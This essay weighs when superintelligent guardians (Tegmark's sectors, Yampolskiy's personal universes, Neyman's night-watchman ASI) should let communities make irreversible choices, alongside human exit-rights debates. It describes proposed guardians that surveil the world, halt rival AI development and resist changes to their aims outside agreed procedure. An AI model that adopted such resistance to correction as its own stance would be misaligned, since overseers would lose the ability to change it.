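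People can move between sectors quickly on a hypersonic transport system. Someone who breaks a local rule can accept the punishment or leave that sector forever, except in the prison sector, where nobody has this choice. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to jail, or they can leave and never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. This is a stronger exit right than the one Kukathas asks for, because the AI supplies the transport and there is always somewhere to go. But the AI still allows the sector to separate the women from everyone they know who stays behind.

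The covenant community could have a religious sector, but the ruling AI would not have to keep the sector's rules forever. An AI trying to make people happy would have good reason to change a sector that made most of its residents miserable. The plateau farmers could live in something like the traditional sector, although that sector's freedom from disease depends on the AI they want to renounce. The merging community could merge until its joint mind became a rival superintelligence.

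### A separate world for each person

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes confinement to its limit by proposing a separate simulated world for each person. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy 2019) divides the problem of aligning AI with humanity into three steps: learn what each person values, combine those values, and build a system that acts on the result. Yampolskiy thinks the second step is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes to skip it. If someone solves the first step, a superintelligence could run a universe for each person and keep adjusting it to that person's values. He would use a personal version of the standard in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

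You could be a king in your universe, or a slave or a villain, without hurting anyone, because the other inhabitants could be characters with no minds. Yampolskiy also suggests an "undo button" for experiences that people regret. Two or more people could share a universe if they agreed on values, and each would have a "divorce" option in case it went badly.

Another superintelligence would still be needed as a guardian, to protect the physical world on which the simulations ran and divide resources between them. Yampolskiy admits that some people want to control others and might try to sabotage the simulations or the physical world, though he expects the physical world to be easier to secure once most people have left it.

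He also thinks it would probably be best if people forgot that they were in a simulation, to protect them from feeling that nothing outside their own minds is real. That would undermine effective exit, since people can't ask to leave a simulation they have forgotten they are in. The guardian could wake people from time to time and ask whether they wanted to stay. Yampolskiy similarly proposes measuring satisfaction by letting people judge a recording of their simulated lives from outside, or try other universes and compare.

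Each covenant founder could have an island where everybody kept the law forever, and no real child would be bound by it. But most religious parents want their actual children to share their faith, and characters who behave like those children would not satisfy them. Yampolskiy claims that his scheme is better for everyone except people who want others to have worse lives by those others' own standards. The exception should also include the many people who wish others well and want to live with them. If the founders and their children shared one universe, the divorce option would let the children leave, so the law would not be permanent for them. It is unclear whether a founder who wanted an unbreakable vow could have the undo button removed.

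The merging community has a different problem with divorce, because at some point there are no longer two people to separate. The abstaining community could have a plateau with no machines on it, but its farmers would be living inside a machine, and they would have to forget this to believe they had renounced technology.

### The night watchman

A more recent proposal, Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025), gives the guardian, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), much less to do. Neyman, an alignment researcher, takes the term "night-watchman" from Nozick's minimal state. In his scenario, the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and expect to reach it within a year or two of handing important decisions to AI. Researchers have more or less worked out how to align it, but the side that is behind might start a war, or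 a small group might release an engineered virus. Neyman suggests that the leading powers build one superintelligence to keep the peace, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty. They would first agree on a written list of its duties and then check that its developers had trained it to follow the list.

The watchman's main duty is to prevent invasions, genocide and other large-scale violence. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell it that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. National police would still deal with individual murders. Some powers might demand exceptions before they agreed, and Neyman reluctantly accepts that an exception for Taiwan could be needed to win China's support.

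The watchman has to observe enough of the world to do this. Neyman wants the surveillance to be as unintrusive as possible, and expects bioterrorism to be harder to detect than an invasion but still manageable. One reader of the essay commented that an AI inspector's memory, unlike a human's, could be wiped, so that only a report on weapons left the building. Another replied that people would have no reason to trust a promise to search only for weapons, and that governments would be tempted to use the same searches for other things.

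The greatest threat to the watchman is another superintelligence, so it would stop training runs that might produce one, or audit the resulting system to make sure it would not break the peace. The watchman would also keep improving itself, which would raise the level of AI it could safely allow. This distinguishes it from the "Gatekeeper", another of Tegmark's futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the Gatekeeper as interfering only as much as necessary to prevent a second superintelligence, with technological progress "forever stymied".

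Neyman also gives the watchman duties beyond keeping the peace. It would block early claims to space and resist any attempt to change its aims outside an agreed procedure. It would stop underhanded bargaining, such as an American threat to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. It would also prevent lock-in, though Neyman says very little about this duty. He thinks we should fear permanent lock-in early in the transition to superintelligence, and gives entrenched authoritarianism enforced by AI as one type. He does not say whether a community's choice of permanence for itself would count as lock-in.

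A watchman that only kept the peace would let the covenant community proceed, since the founders voted unanimously and are not attacking anyone. But a watchman with a duty to prevent lock-in would see an AI about to enforce an unchangeable law on everyone ever born on the island, which looks a lot like AI-enforced authoritarianism. The founders' consent is the main difference, and it does not cover the 12,000 children already living there. Neyman's argument against early claims to space, that today's powers do not speak for future people, would also count against the covenant.

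Perhaps the duty covers only lock-in on the scale of countries or the world, and one island would be too small to matter. This would fit Neyman's view that the watchman should ignore small crimes, but ten thousand such islands would be harder to ignore. Or the duty might apply only during the dangerous early years, and the watchman would tell the founders to wait.

Keeping the peace would not guarantee exit either. If the island's police stopped a nineteen-year-old from boarding a boat, Neyman's watchman would probably treat it as a local matter, whereas Alexander's UniGov would send its army. Another commenter asked who could step in when a state brutally oppressed its citizens without invading anybody. Neyman's list covers genocide but is unclear about lesser oppression. The duty to prevent lock-in may therefore be the only one that protects the nineteen-year-old, and the watchman would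 carry it out by forbidding the covenant. A duty to keep the harbour open would also help her, and it would restrict the founders much less.

Neyman expects disputes about what the duties mean and suggests several ways to settle them. A panel of people could decide, as courts do now, or the watchman could simulate a panel. The watchman could also work out a fair bargain between the world's powers, weighted by how much power each has. This last method would give the islanders almost no say over whether their law counted as lock-in. One commenter would instead have several watchmen with separate territories and let people move between them, so one watchman might accept a covenant that another refused.

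The watchman would probably monitor the merging community most closely. As that community's minds became more capable, they would start to look like a rival superintelligence, and the watchman would have to audit or stop them. As the watchman itself improved, it could let them advance further, provided they remained less capable than it was. The watchman would protect the abstaining community from invasion, but it would not have to keep salesmen out. If it promised to refuse technology to the founders' descendants, it would help create the lock-in it is supposed to prevent.

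### Technology spheres and *The Accord*

A looser proposal, from online discussions of AI, would separate people by technology rather than by belief. The Amish and uncontacted tribes already live somewhat like this, and most outsiders leave them alone. Superintelligences would not run countries of unenhanced people. People with brain implants would live in new places, such as desert cities or space colonies, where most of their neighbours also had implants. Each of these "spheres" would decide whom to admit, and people would mostly move from low-technology spheres to high-technology ones. Someone who grew up with the technology of 2020 might move to the Moon at seventy for treatment that made her young again, but a low-technology sphere could refuse people from more advanced ones.

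A sphere could also have a "no spoilers" rule. If its members wanted to discover scientific truths for themselves, the superintelligences would not tell them how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, or even whether it could be proved.

Spheres suit the abstaining community well, but they make leaving it risky. A young farmer who moved to the city might never be allowed back, so she could not try city life for a year and then decide. The no-spoilers rule is harmless when it covers mathematics, but if it also covered medicine, the seventy-year-old might never learn of a treatment worth leaving for. Tegmark's learning sector handles this better, because each person there decides which discoveries to hear about. The merging community would get a new settlement and eventually a great deal of space, since minds without bodies can travel and multiply faster than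 people. Spheres do not settle the covenant community's request, which concerns values rather than technology.

Tim Underwood's science-fiction novel *The Accord* is set in a world that combines Alexander's archipelago with a permanent guardian. An AI takes control of all available resources and provides them to people while respecting their autonomy. Energy and matter are still finite, so Underwood has to consider how a growing population would share them. He wrote the book as a history by an invented historian, with readers' comments after each chapter. A commenter on Neyman's essay recommends it as a picture of what might happen if something like the night watchman stayed in charge of the universe forever, and tentatively favours its system as a baseline for the real future.

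The merging community shows why a guardian needs a rule about creating new citizens. If its 50,000 minds doubled their number every year by copying themselves, they would outnumber eight billion people in a little over 17 years. If everyone alive were entitled to an equal share, the community would then be entitled to more than half of everything. In 2001, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the Solar System once among the people living at the time and requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give that citizen enough computing power or other resources to live on. The merging community could then make as many copies as it could support with its own resources, without reducing anyone else's share.

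The table compares the guardians. The entries for the three communities are inferences from each guardian's general rules.

| Guardian | What it enforces | What it forbids | How a member leaves | Covenant community | Merging community | Abstaining community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Respect for each individual's will | Coercion, aggression and the abuse of created minds | Accepts the standing offer to upload, or joins others who will have her | Yes, for people who still accept the law | Yes, if it absorbs nobody unwilling | Yes, but the Sysop stays and descendants may choose differently |
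| Property-rights zones (no single guardian) | Private property | Taking what others own | No guarantee | Yes, on land it owns | Yes | Yes, until its members decide to sell |
| Ruler of the sectors | Universal rules and each sector's local rules | Harming others, making weapons, building a rival superintelligence | Fast transport to any other sector, except from prison | Yes, with no promise of permanence | Yes, short of a rival superintelligence | Yes, though the AI still prevents famine and disease |
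| Guardian of personal universes | Separation of the simulated worlds and division of resources | Interfering with other people's worlds | "Divorce" from a shared world | Yes, but real children could leave | Yes, but divorce eventually becomes impossible | Only as a simulation |
| Night watchman that only keeps the peace | Peace between countries | Large-scale violence and unsafe rival superintelligences | No guarantee | Yes | Only under audit | Yes, with protection from attack but not from salesmen |
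| Night watchman that also prevents lock-in | Peace, and an open future during the transition | The above, and permanent arrangements | No guarantee | Probably not, or not yet | Only under audit | Yes, but not permanently |
| Technology spheres | Separation by level of technology | Superintelligent rule over unenhanced countries | Easily to a higher level, but to a lower one only by permission | Unsettled | Yes, in a new settlement | Yes, but people who leave may be unable to return |

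## The case for allowing it only where members can really leave

Most of the proposed guardians would let the covenant founders have their island, but several would do nothing to help an islander who wanted to leave. On a stricter view, a community may bind itself only as long as every member can really leave, and the guardian withdraws its permission if any member no longer can.

This view relies on the fact that a law can be irreversible for an island without being irreversible for any islander. If a woman can leave at nineteen or at fifty, with enough to live on and a country that will accept her, the founders' choice doesn't bind her for life. The founders still get a place where the law never changes, and lose only the power to keep people there. Founders who want willing believers should not mind that loss much.

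The view also gives the community a way to justify its law to people who never voted on it. A girl born on the island has done nothing that looks like consent to that law except stay there. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that he agreed to obey them by staying, because he had seventy years in which to leave. David Hume objected in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no free choice to leave his country. Saying that the peasant consents by staying, he argued, is like saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority because he is free to jump into the sea. The conditional view accepts the argument in the *Crito* only for people who can really leave, because Hume's objection holds for everyone else.

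As the philosopher Leslie Green (1998) notes in *Rights of Exit*, John Locke thought that express consent binds a person "perpetually and indispensably" until the government dissolves. Someone who has consented only by living on the land may give it up and join another commonwealth. Locke would therefore hold the covenant's founders to their vow for life but let their children leave if they gave up their inheritance. The conditional view is more generous to both. It would let founders leave too, and whether a child can really leave depends partly on whether she would have anything to live on without her inheritance.

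### Why those who need to leave often can't

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin gave the best-known argument against relying on a formal exit right in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that the people who most need to leave a patriarchal community are often the least able to. Girls may get less schooling than their brothers and marry early, sometimes with little say. They also learn that a good woman obeys. Each of these gives a woman a reason to leave but also deprives her of something she would need outside, such as qualifications, savings or confidence. A formal exit right is therefore most useful to people who probably need it least, such as unmarried sons with a trade.

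Miriam Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, gives the example of Bedouin women in Israel. If a woman divorces, her own family may refuse to support her. Under the religious law that applies to Muslims there, fathers gain custody of boys over seven and girls over nine. A mother with an eight-year-old son may therefore have to leave him behind if she goes, even though nobody is using force to keep her.

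Okin thought the state should not only make it easier to leave such groups but also enforce individual rights inside them, even for women who would reject those rights. She made an exception for groups that had recently suffered oppression, if their women supported a practice and gave good reasons for it in a setting where nobody could intimidate them. Zucker objects that asking for good reasons treats these women as victims who can't mean what they say. Supporters of the conditional view accept Okin's account of the problem but not her full remedy. They insist that a woman have a way out, but would not interfere if she then preferred to obey her elders.

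Green made a related point in an earlier essay, "Internal Minorities and Their Rights". Minority groups have minorities of their own, such as women, gay members and dissenters, and both the group and the wider society can harm them. Leaving a religion or culture is risky and painful, so someone's failure to leave does not show that she stayed voluntarily.

Green's *Rights of Exit* compares groups with states. Churches, universities and families impose rules that would be plainly unjust if a state imposed them, and people often tell members who complain to "love it or leave it". But citizens can leave states too, and few people think Denmark may ban Catholicism just because Catholics can move to Sweden. Someone who thinks exit is enough for groups must therefore show that leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members need no other rights. Green adds that Kukathas's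 reply, that people may freely take on large risks, misses this point.

A superintelligent guardian could make leaving a country almost as easy as leaving a club. That would weaken the argument from risk but not make every rule acceptable. A community that flogged people for missing prayers would still wrong someone who could leave the next morning. Effective exit therefore seems necessary for a permanent community, but not sufficient. The guardian would also need a short list of things no community may do to anyone.

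### Protecting a group and restricting its members

Will Kymlicka's distinction between external protections and internal restrictions helps sort the communities' requests. An external protection shields a group from outsiders' decisions, as when a small nation reserves its fishing grounds for its own people. An internal restriction limits what members may do, usually to protect the group from dissent, as when a church punishes members for reading forbidden books. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support external protections that make groups more equal and object to restrictions on members' freedom to question and revise their way of life. Even when a restriction is objectionable, he is reluctant to let a state impose liberal rules on a national minority by force except in extreme cases.

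Janet Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, summarises Kymlicka's view that groups protecting themselves from outsiders mostly just want to survive, and need not threaten their own members' autonomy. She thinks the problems with cultural rights go deeper. One difficulty is that the same rule can both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its members. Kymlicka recognises that when an indigenous people holds its land in common to stop outsiders from buying it, members also find it harder to borrow against the land.

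In the abstaining community, a rule can change from an external protection into an internal restriction without anyone rewriting it. While everyone on the plateau rejects modern medicine, a guardian that turns away drug salesmen is protecting the farmers from outside pressure. Once a farmer wants antibiotics for her daughter, the same guardian is restricting one of the community's own members. Effective exit partly solves this problem because the farmer can take her daughter to a hospital across the border, and it would solve more of it if she could bring her daughter home afterwards.

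### What makes exit effective

Writers who want more than a formal right to leave disagree about how much more. Zucker lists four conditions proposed by the political theorist William Galston. A member must know about other ways of life, be able to compare them with her own, be fit to take part in them, and be free from brainwashing. Jeff Spinner-Halev, another political theorist, asks only that members have freedom from physical abuse, decent food and health care, the ability to socialise with others, a basic education, and some awareness that a mainstream society exists. The two differ most over what schools must teach.

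Whether members can really leave also depends on the society outside. Sigal Ben-Porath, in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (2010), argues for combining narrow exit rights with "entrance paths" into general society. Zucker points out that places with a long ethnic conflict may have no neutral society to enter. An Arab woman in Israel, for example, does not join the Jewish majority by leaving her community.

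A member may also want to leave only part of her life behind. In a paper on the right to emigrate, Sharp distinguishes leaving a territory from leaving a social group, since emigrants often keep their ties. One islander might want to move near a mainland hospital but keep her faith, while another might lose her faith but want to keep her house. The covenant law ties living on the island to the faith, so the second islander has to give up more than she wants to.

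Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) divides the costs of leaving according to what a liberal state can and should do about them:

- **Intrinsic costs** are part of what leaving means, and no state can remove them. A Catholic whose church excommunicates her loses the sacraments, and a government can't provide substitutes that she would recognise as sacraments.
- **Associative costs** come from other people's freedom to choose their company. If her brothers stop speaking to her, a state could try to make them resume, but it should not.
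- **External costs** are losses that the group has no right to impose, such as losing a job for religious reasons when the job has nothing to do with religion. The state should prevent these or make up for them.

On this more precise version of the conditional view, leaving can be painful and still count as effective, because a rule against all painful exits would forbid most communities worth belonging to. The guardian's task is to remove the external costs. Barry's categories don't settle what to do when intrinsic and associative costs are so high that almost nobody leaves, and they are hard to apply when a community's religion covers everything its members own.

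### Hofer v. Hofer

The Supreme Court of Canada faced that problem in 1970. Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and hold all their property in common. Members of the Interlake Colony in Manitoba had agreed to articles under which everything belonged to the colony and nobody who left or was expelled could take a share. The colony expelled several members after they joined the Radio Church of God, an American denomination with different teachings. The expelled members sued for a share of the assets they had helped build.

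The majority ruled against them. Justice Ritchie held that Hutterites do not separate farming from faith, so the colony was an arm of the church and not a business partnership that its members could dissolve. Chief Justice Cartwright, who agreed with the result, thought that a person keeps his religious freedom even if he agrees to give up certain assets on leaving a church. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church may not make rules that take this freedom away. In his view, changing religion was nearly impossible for a Hutterite who would lose everything, including his livelihood.

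The majority's view has the advantage of consistency. In *Reverend Joseph K. Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), a Canadian appeal court held that Hutterites owed income tax on the subsistence they received from their colony but not on a share of its profits. If members have no share while they belong, the colony does not deprive them of one when they leave. Payouts could also destroy a colony. Suppose 100 people farm land and machinery worth $10 million, and each may take a hundredth of that value on leaving. If thirty leave, the colony has to raise $3 million and may have to sell the fields that support the other seventy.

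But Pigeon's point is stronger for people born in a colony, who may have worked there for thirty years before they question its faith. Calling their poverty part of the religion turns an external cost into an intrinsic one by definition, and any community could do the same. One solution is to pay leavers for their work without dividing up the land. At $2,000 for each year of adult work, someone who left after thirty years would get $60,000. Thirty such people would get $1.8 million in total as they left, which could still hurt a poor colony.

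Expulsion can also look like exit. In another Hutterite dispute, *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada overturned an expulsion because the man had not received adequate notice. Hutterites traditionally punish members by shunning them, which can range from making them eat and worship alone to avoiding them completely. They regard a member who refuses the punishment as having removed himself. A guardian that only counted departures would record him as having used his exit right.

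The court has since limited its role in such disputes. ReligLaw's *Canadian supreme court refuses to invalidate archbishops expulsion of church members* reports its 2021 ruling that members of voluntary associations have no free-standing right to procedural fairness. A court can intervene only to enforce a legal right, such as one based on a contract or a claim to property. A community could therefore limit the courts' power to intervene by giving its members as few of these rights as possible, so the guardian would have to write the right to leave into the framework.

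### Voice, and ways of leaving only in part

Members can also stay and complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation in decline, exit (going elsewhere) and voice (speaking up to improve it). A threat to leave makes complaints more effective, but people who can leave easily have less reason to complain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with it. The customers most likely to force an improvement had switched to trucks, and the railway could survive without them because the state paid its losses.

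The same thing could happen on the covenant island. Suppose 60 of every 100 adults want a gentler marriage law and 40 do not. If half of the reformers leave, the remaining 30 are outnumbered by the 40 who oppose the change. Easy exit could therefore make a strict community stricter, which is worse for anyone who stays because of a sick parent. On the other hand, Okin argued in an earlier book that the spouse who would do better after a divorce has more influence within the marriage. Similarly, the elders might listen more carefully if every islander had somewhere to go. But even then the elders could not amend the covenant, so islanders could bargain over how they treat one another but could escape the law only by leaving.

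The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar wants to help people who have good reasons to stay. One of her examples is Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico who married a Navajo man. The Pueblo granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Martinez's children grew up in the Pueblo but could not vote there or inherit her home. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim. A right to leave did not help her, because she wanted her children to be able to stay.

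In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), Shachar proposes dividing authority within each area of law between the group and the state, so that neither controls the whole area. A religious court might decide who is married and whose children count as members, while the state decides who gets the house and the children after a divorce. At fixed points, a member who has been failed by one authority can turn to the other. Under such a rule, an islander whose religious court had done nothing about maintenance for six months could take that question to the guardian without giving up her faith or her home. Shachar expects the risk of losing members this way to make both authorities treat them better.

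This would help more women than a boat ticket, but it would give the founders much less, since Shachar would hand part of their law to someone else. She also relies on members to use their options, and a woman whose neighbours would call her a traitor for going to the guardian may not dare.

In *Beyond exit rights* (2009), Daniel Weinstock argues that exit is the wrong focus for this debate. A good reason to agree is that people find it hard to leave a community largely because it matters to them. A state that tried to make every exit easy would therefore have to weaken the ties that make communities valuable, but if it left those ties alone, many members would never use their right to leave. It might do more good to ask how authorities affect the people who stay.

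Zucker would instead widen the idea of exit to a range, which she calls "gradational exit", that includes withdrawing from a single practice and has leaving the group altogether at one end. A woman might refuse an arranged marriage but keep going to the same temple. Even strict communities often leave room for this. In the polygamous community of Bountiful, British Columbia, for example, the researcher Angela Campbell found that weddings had begun to look more like mainstream ones. The legal theorist Denise Réaume, whom Green cites, argues that groups' standards are often vague, which gives dissenters some space.

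An AI that applied a religious law exactly, forever, could remove this space. A village priest may pretend not to notice who has stopped fasting. If the covenant AI noticed every lapse and could not overlook any, an islander would have to obey completely or leave. The founders could avoid this by writing some leniency into the law before they fixed it, but they would have to decide in advance which lapses to forgive.

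### Kukathas's reply

Kukathas rejects effective exit because of what a central authority would have to do to secure it. Mark Friedman's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* describes his argument, which is directed at Nozick's minimal state. Kukathas argues that a state that guarantees exit has to decide "how easy exit is to be". It also has to collect taxes, which communities that produce little surplus might be unable to pay. Eventually, he argues, it will use its power to reshape society in its own interests. Friedman answers that this objection applies to actual states, whereas Nozick was defending an ideal one.

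Kukathas is right that there is no obvious point at which a guardian should stop helping people leave. The guardian might begin by paying for boats, then send counsellors when people are too frightened to use them, then decide that parents are causing the fear. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), Kukathas notes that a right of exit depends on the group, the society outside it and the position of the person leaving. A monk, a mother of five and a seventy-year-old farmer would need different kinds of help, so the guardian would have a great deal of discretion.

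Barry's categories limit that discretion, since they let the guardian act over stolen wages but not over disappointed parents. A superintelligence that can prevent every war can already interfere with every family, whether or not its job includes protecting exit. So in that world Kukathas's argument is mainly about what the guardian should be told to do, and a narrow duty to keep exit open is easier to check than a broad duty to prevent oppression.

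Another reply comes from Zucker, who argues that writers on exit treat the state as a bystander when it often helped create the conditions that trap people, for instance by making it hard for minority women to get welfare or legal aid. A guardian that had promised the abstaining founders that it would keep medicine off the plateau would be even less of a bystander, because it would be one of the reasons a sick farmer had to leave to get treatment. It should therefore at least pay for her journey.

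### What a guardian could and could not supply

The simplest way to help people leave is to give them money. If only those who left received a large payment, a devout community could fairly complain that the guardian was bribing its children. Paying everybody the same yearly income, wherever they live, would avoid this. Members could pledge this year's payment to the community, but not the payments for years after they leave. When someone left, the community would lose only the payments it had received on that person's behalf, and it would not have to sell any land.

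Information is harder to provide than transport, because an abstaining community may want to hear as little as possible about life elsewhere. The guardian could ask each adult privately once a year whether she wanted to leave, and tell her more only if she asked. Medical care would need to include treatment for conditions the community had left untreated, since a flat in the city is little use to a farmer with failing kidneys.

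Being able to return would also help, but requiring the community to take people back would limit its freedom to choose its members. A reasonable compromise might be to guarantee people one return within a year of leaving, after which the community could decide whether to readmit them.

A superintelligence could reduce some associative costs. Suppose six friends on the island would each leave if the other five did, but none dares to say so and all six stay. If the guardian asked them separately and revealed the answers only when all six had said yes, they could leave together. No existing state could do this reliably. But it would also be a very effective way to empty a community, and a guardian that suggested leaving to people who had not raised it would be doing what Kukathas fears.

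The guardian could not replace the family or the faith that a woman loses by leaving. It could carry her letters, but it should not make her mother answer them, and even a convincing imitation of her mother would be no substitute. If she believes that leaving will damn her, no endowment could compensate her for that. The guardian might be able to change her brain so that she no longer believed this or missed home. But that would make leaving painless by changing her, which is as objectionable as a community changing its members to make them content to stay.

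### Leaving a merged mind

The guardian can keep checking whether islanders can really leave, and stop enforcing the covenant if they can't. For the merging community, it must check before members take the irreversible step.

In the early stages of a merger, leaving is a medical problem. A surgeon could remove the implants, and the guardian could make sure the member was able to live without them. Once the members have become one mind, it is not obvious who would hold the exit right. If part of that mind regrets the merger, the regret may be a passing doubt of the whole mind rather than the wish of a former member.

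Suppose the valley tries to separate a founder, Anna, from the merged mind. If the guardian had stored a copy of her mind from before the merger, it could start the copy. But the copy would remember nothing since then, and the merged mind would continue unchanged, so it is doubtful that anyone would have left. The guardian could instead try to build a separate mind out of the merged one, using Anna's early memories and some of the memories she has shared since. But other founders have an equal claim to the shared memories, and someone would have to choose which traits were Anna's. The result might be a person who deserves freedom and resources of her own but is not the woman who joined.

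The conditional view would therefore let the valley merge only as far as each member can still separate. It could allow the final step only by making an exception, as Nozick would, for adults who knowingly give up their own ability to leave. That exception could not cover minds created afterwards.

| Effective exit requires | Covenant community | Merging community | Abstaining community |
|---|---|---|---|
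| Knowledge | A private yearly offer that the religious court cannot block | A warning before the irreversible step, and a private offer while members can still separate | A private yearly offer, with details of outside life only on request |
| Means | A personal income that follows the leaver; a fair share of property and custody after divorce | Enough computing power or income to live as a separate person | A personal income, housing and training for work outside |
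| Survival | Protection from retaliation; reversal of any brain alteration that she did not choose | Safe removal of implants; after uploading, a body or a computer that others do not control | Treatment for diseases that went untreated on the plateau |
| Somewhere to go | A country that admits her, and ideally one where she can practise a milder form of the faith | A society that accepts separated people and uploads | A place whose technology she can learn to use |
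| Return | One trial year, if the community can fairly be made to accept it | Possible for implants; a second merger would not restore the first | One trial year, including for people who received treatment outside |
| What the guardian cannot supply | Family who refuse contact, and the faith itself | The shared mental life of the group | Family who refuse contact, and life in a community without the technology |
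| Who leaves | The islander, unless she chose unshakeable faith, in which case she may never be able to want to | The member before full merger; afterwards an earlier copy or a new mind, and possibly nobody who joined | The farmer |

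## The case for postponing irreversible choices everywhere

On the conditional view, the guardian would let the covenant founders fix their law once every islander could really leave. Others think the guardian should refuse for now, even if exit were perfect and nobody objected. They argue that nobody yet knows enough to commit permanently to religious law, merged minds or life without machines, and that people who wait can still choose them later. Someone can hold this view without opposing any of the three.

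### The long reflection and viatopia

Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, and only then decide what to do with the future. In a passage of *The Precipice* quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, he calls the period between these two steps the Long Reflection, during which people would work out which possible future would best fulfil humanity's potential.

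Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. *Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several, including "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Greaves and colleagues, and thousands or millions of years from Wei Dai. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, as Stefan Torges recalls in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026).

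MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, viatopia, of which the long reflection is one possible form. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a temporary condition in which society is heading for one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but can see that a good education will keep her options open. Society would likewise want wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and ways to avoid war, whatever it later decided to aim for. It would also want to keep a wide variety of futures possible and help people reflect on their values.

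MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it, but their designs have tended to horrify later generations. Protopians (the futurist Kevin Kelly's term) solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, for instance when people must decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

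### Why a willing community should wait

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a really good future is a narrow target, and that even a world of abundance could contain a moral catastrophe. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. If the target is narrow and nobody knows where it is, a community that chooses now will probably miss it. Unanimity among its founders does little to change this, because people who already agree are unlikely to notice a mistake they share.

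Effective exit protects people from a community that is worse than the others, but not from an error that nearly everyone is making. Suppose some thoughtful settlers had fixed their laws permanently in 1700. They might well have allowed slavery, and a settler who left would probably have moved somewhere that allowed it too. Other places later abolished slavery, but the settlers' descendants could not have changed their own laws and would have had to leave home to live without it.

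Some communities also lose surprisingly little by waiting. The covenant founders can keep every fast and festival in the meantime, and the farmers on the plateau can go on refusing machines. Both groups give up only the power to bind their descendants and their own later selves. The merging community gives up more, because nobody can try out the last stage of a merger and then go back.

The case for a long reflection does not by itself justify a ban on every permanent choice. A research agenda quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* suggests a long reflection before irreversible decisions of "immense importance", such as whether to spread to the stars. A permanent choice by an island of 62,000 people is not obviously that important, and it is also unclear whether the night watchman's duty to prevent lock-in covers it. Supporters of a general ban can reply that the founders are also asking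 the guardian for a permanent promise, and that each such promise leaves later generations less able to change what the guardian does. This is a good reason to refuse the promise, but a weaker reason to stop founders who want to alter only their own brains.

### Variety as a stage or as a settlement

*Why viatopia is important* quotes an earlier description by MacAskill, in which many moral points of view flourish while many possible futures remain open. This is a lot like Nozick's framework, except that MacAskill wants variety largely because it should help society find its way to something better, whereas for Nozick the framework of free communities is already the utopia. If the communities still disagreed about everything after a thousand years, Nozick could be satisfied as long as people had chosen freely, but MacAskill would want to know whether society was still on track. For Nozick,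 a community that stops asking questions in its first year is using its freedom, while on the viatopian view it has dropped out of a search that everyone else is continuing.

The two views could still lead to the same outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, ask whether groups that never agree could reach such a future through compromise and trade. Variety might then last forever. But trade requires partners who can accept new terms, and people on an island whose law nobody can amend can accept only terms the law already allows.

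Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) estimates that a society needs roughly 10,000 to a million people in power to have enough variety after AI has transformed the world. This assumes that those people differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do today.

One of the models behind this estimate concerns "bodhisattvas", rare people who have the correct values and devote most of their resources to them. They compete for distant parts of space with "rivals", who want to use the same resources in an incompatible way. Most people don't care about distant galaxies, so if the powerholders include *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves a fraction *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A group of 100 powerholders probably includes neither type, and the expected fraction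 is about 1%. With 10,000 powerholders it is about 43%, and it approaches 50% as the number grows.

Another model covers shared goods that everyone values a little. If each person values a dollar spent on such a good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on her own projects, a deal in which everybody contributes is worthwhile once 1,000 people join. Having a variety of powerholders should also improve reflection, because a lone dictator might hear only from flatterers. Forethought expects most of that benefit to come from the first 10 to 100 powerholders, although up to about 10,000 might help if rare value systems contain insights that others miss. But a larger group is more likely to include someone who would destroy everything, if one person could. Forethought thinks this rather unlikely, warns that all these figures depend heavily on guesses, and suspects that the best number of powerholders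 is higher than its models suggest.

These estimates support keeping plenty of variety during the wait, but not refusing every small community an irreversible choice. If 10,000 sufficiently different people provide most of the benefit, a world of eight billion would lose little of it when 50,000 islanders commit themselves permanently. The founders might be the only people who hold some valuable belief, but a permanent covenant would at least preserve it. They could go on arguing for it, though those with unshakeable faith could no longer learn from the replies.

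### An example with invented numbers

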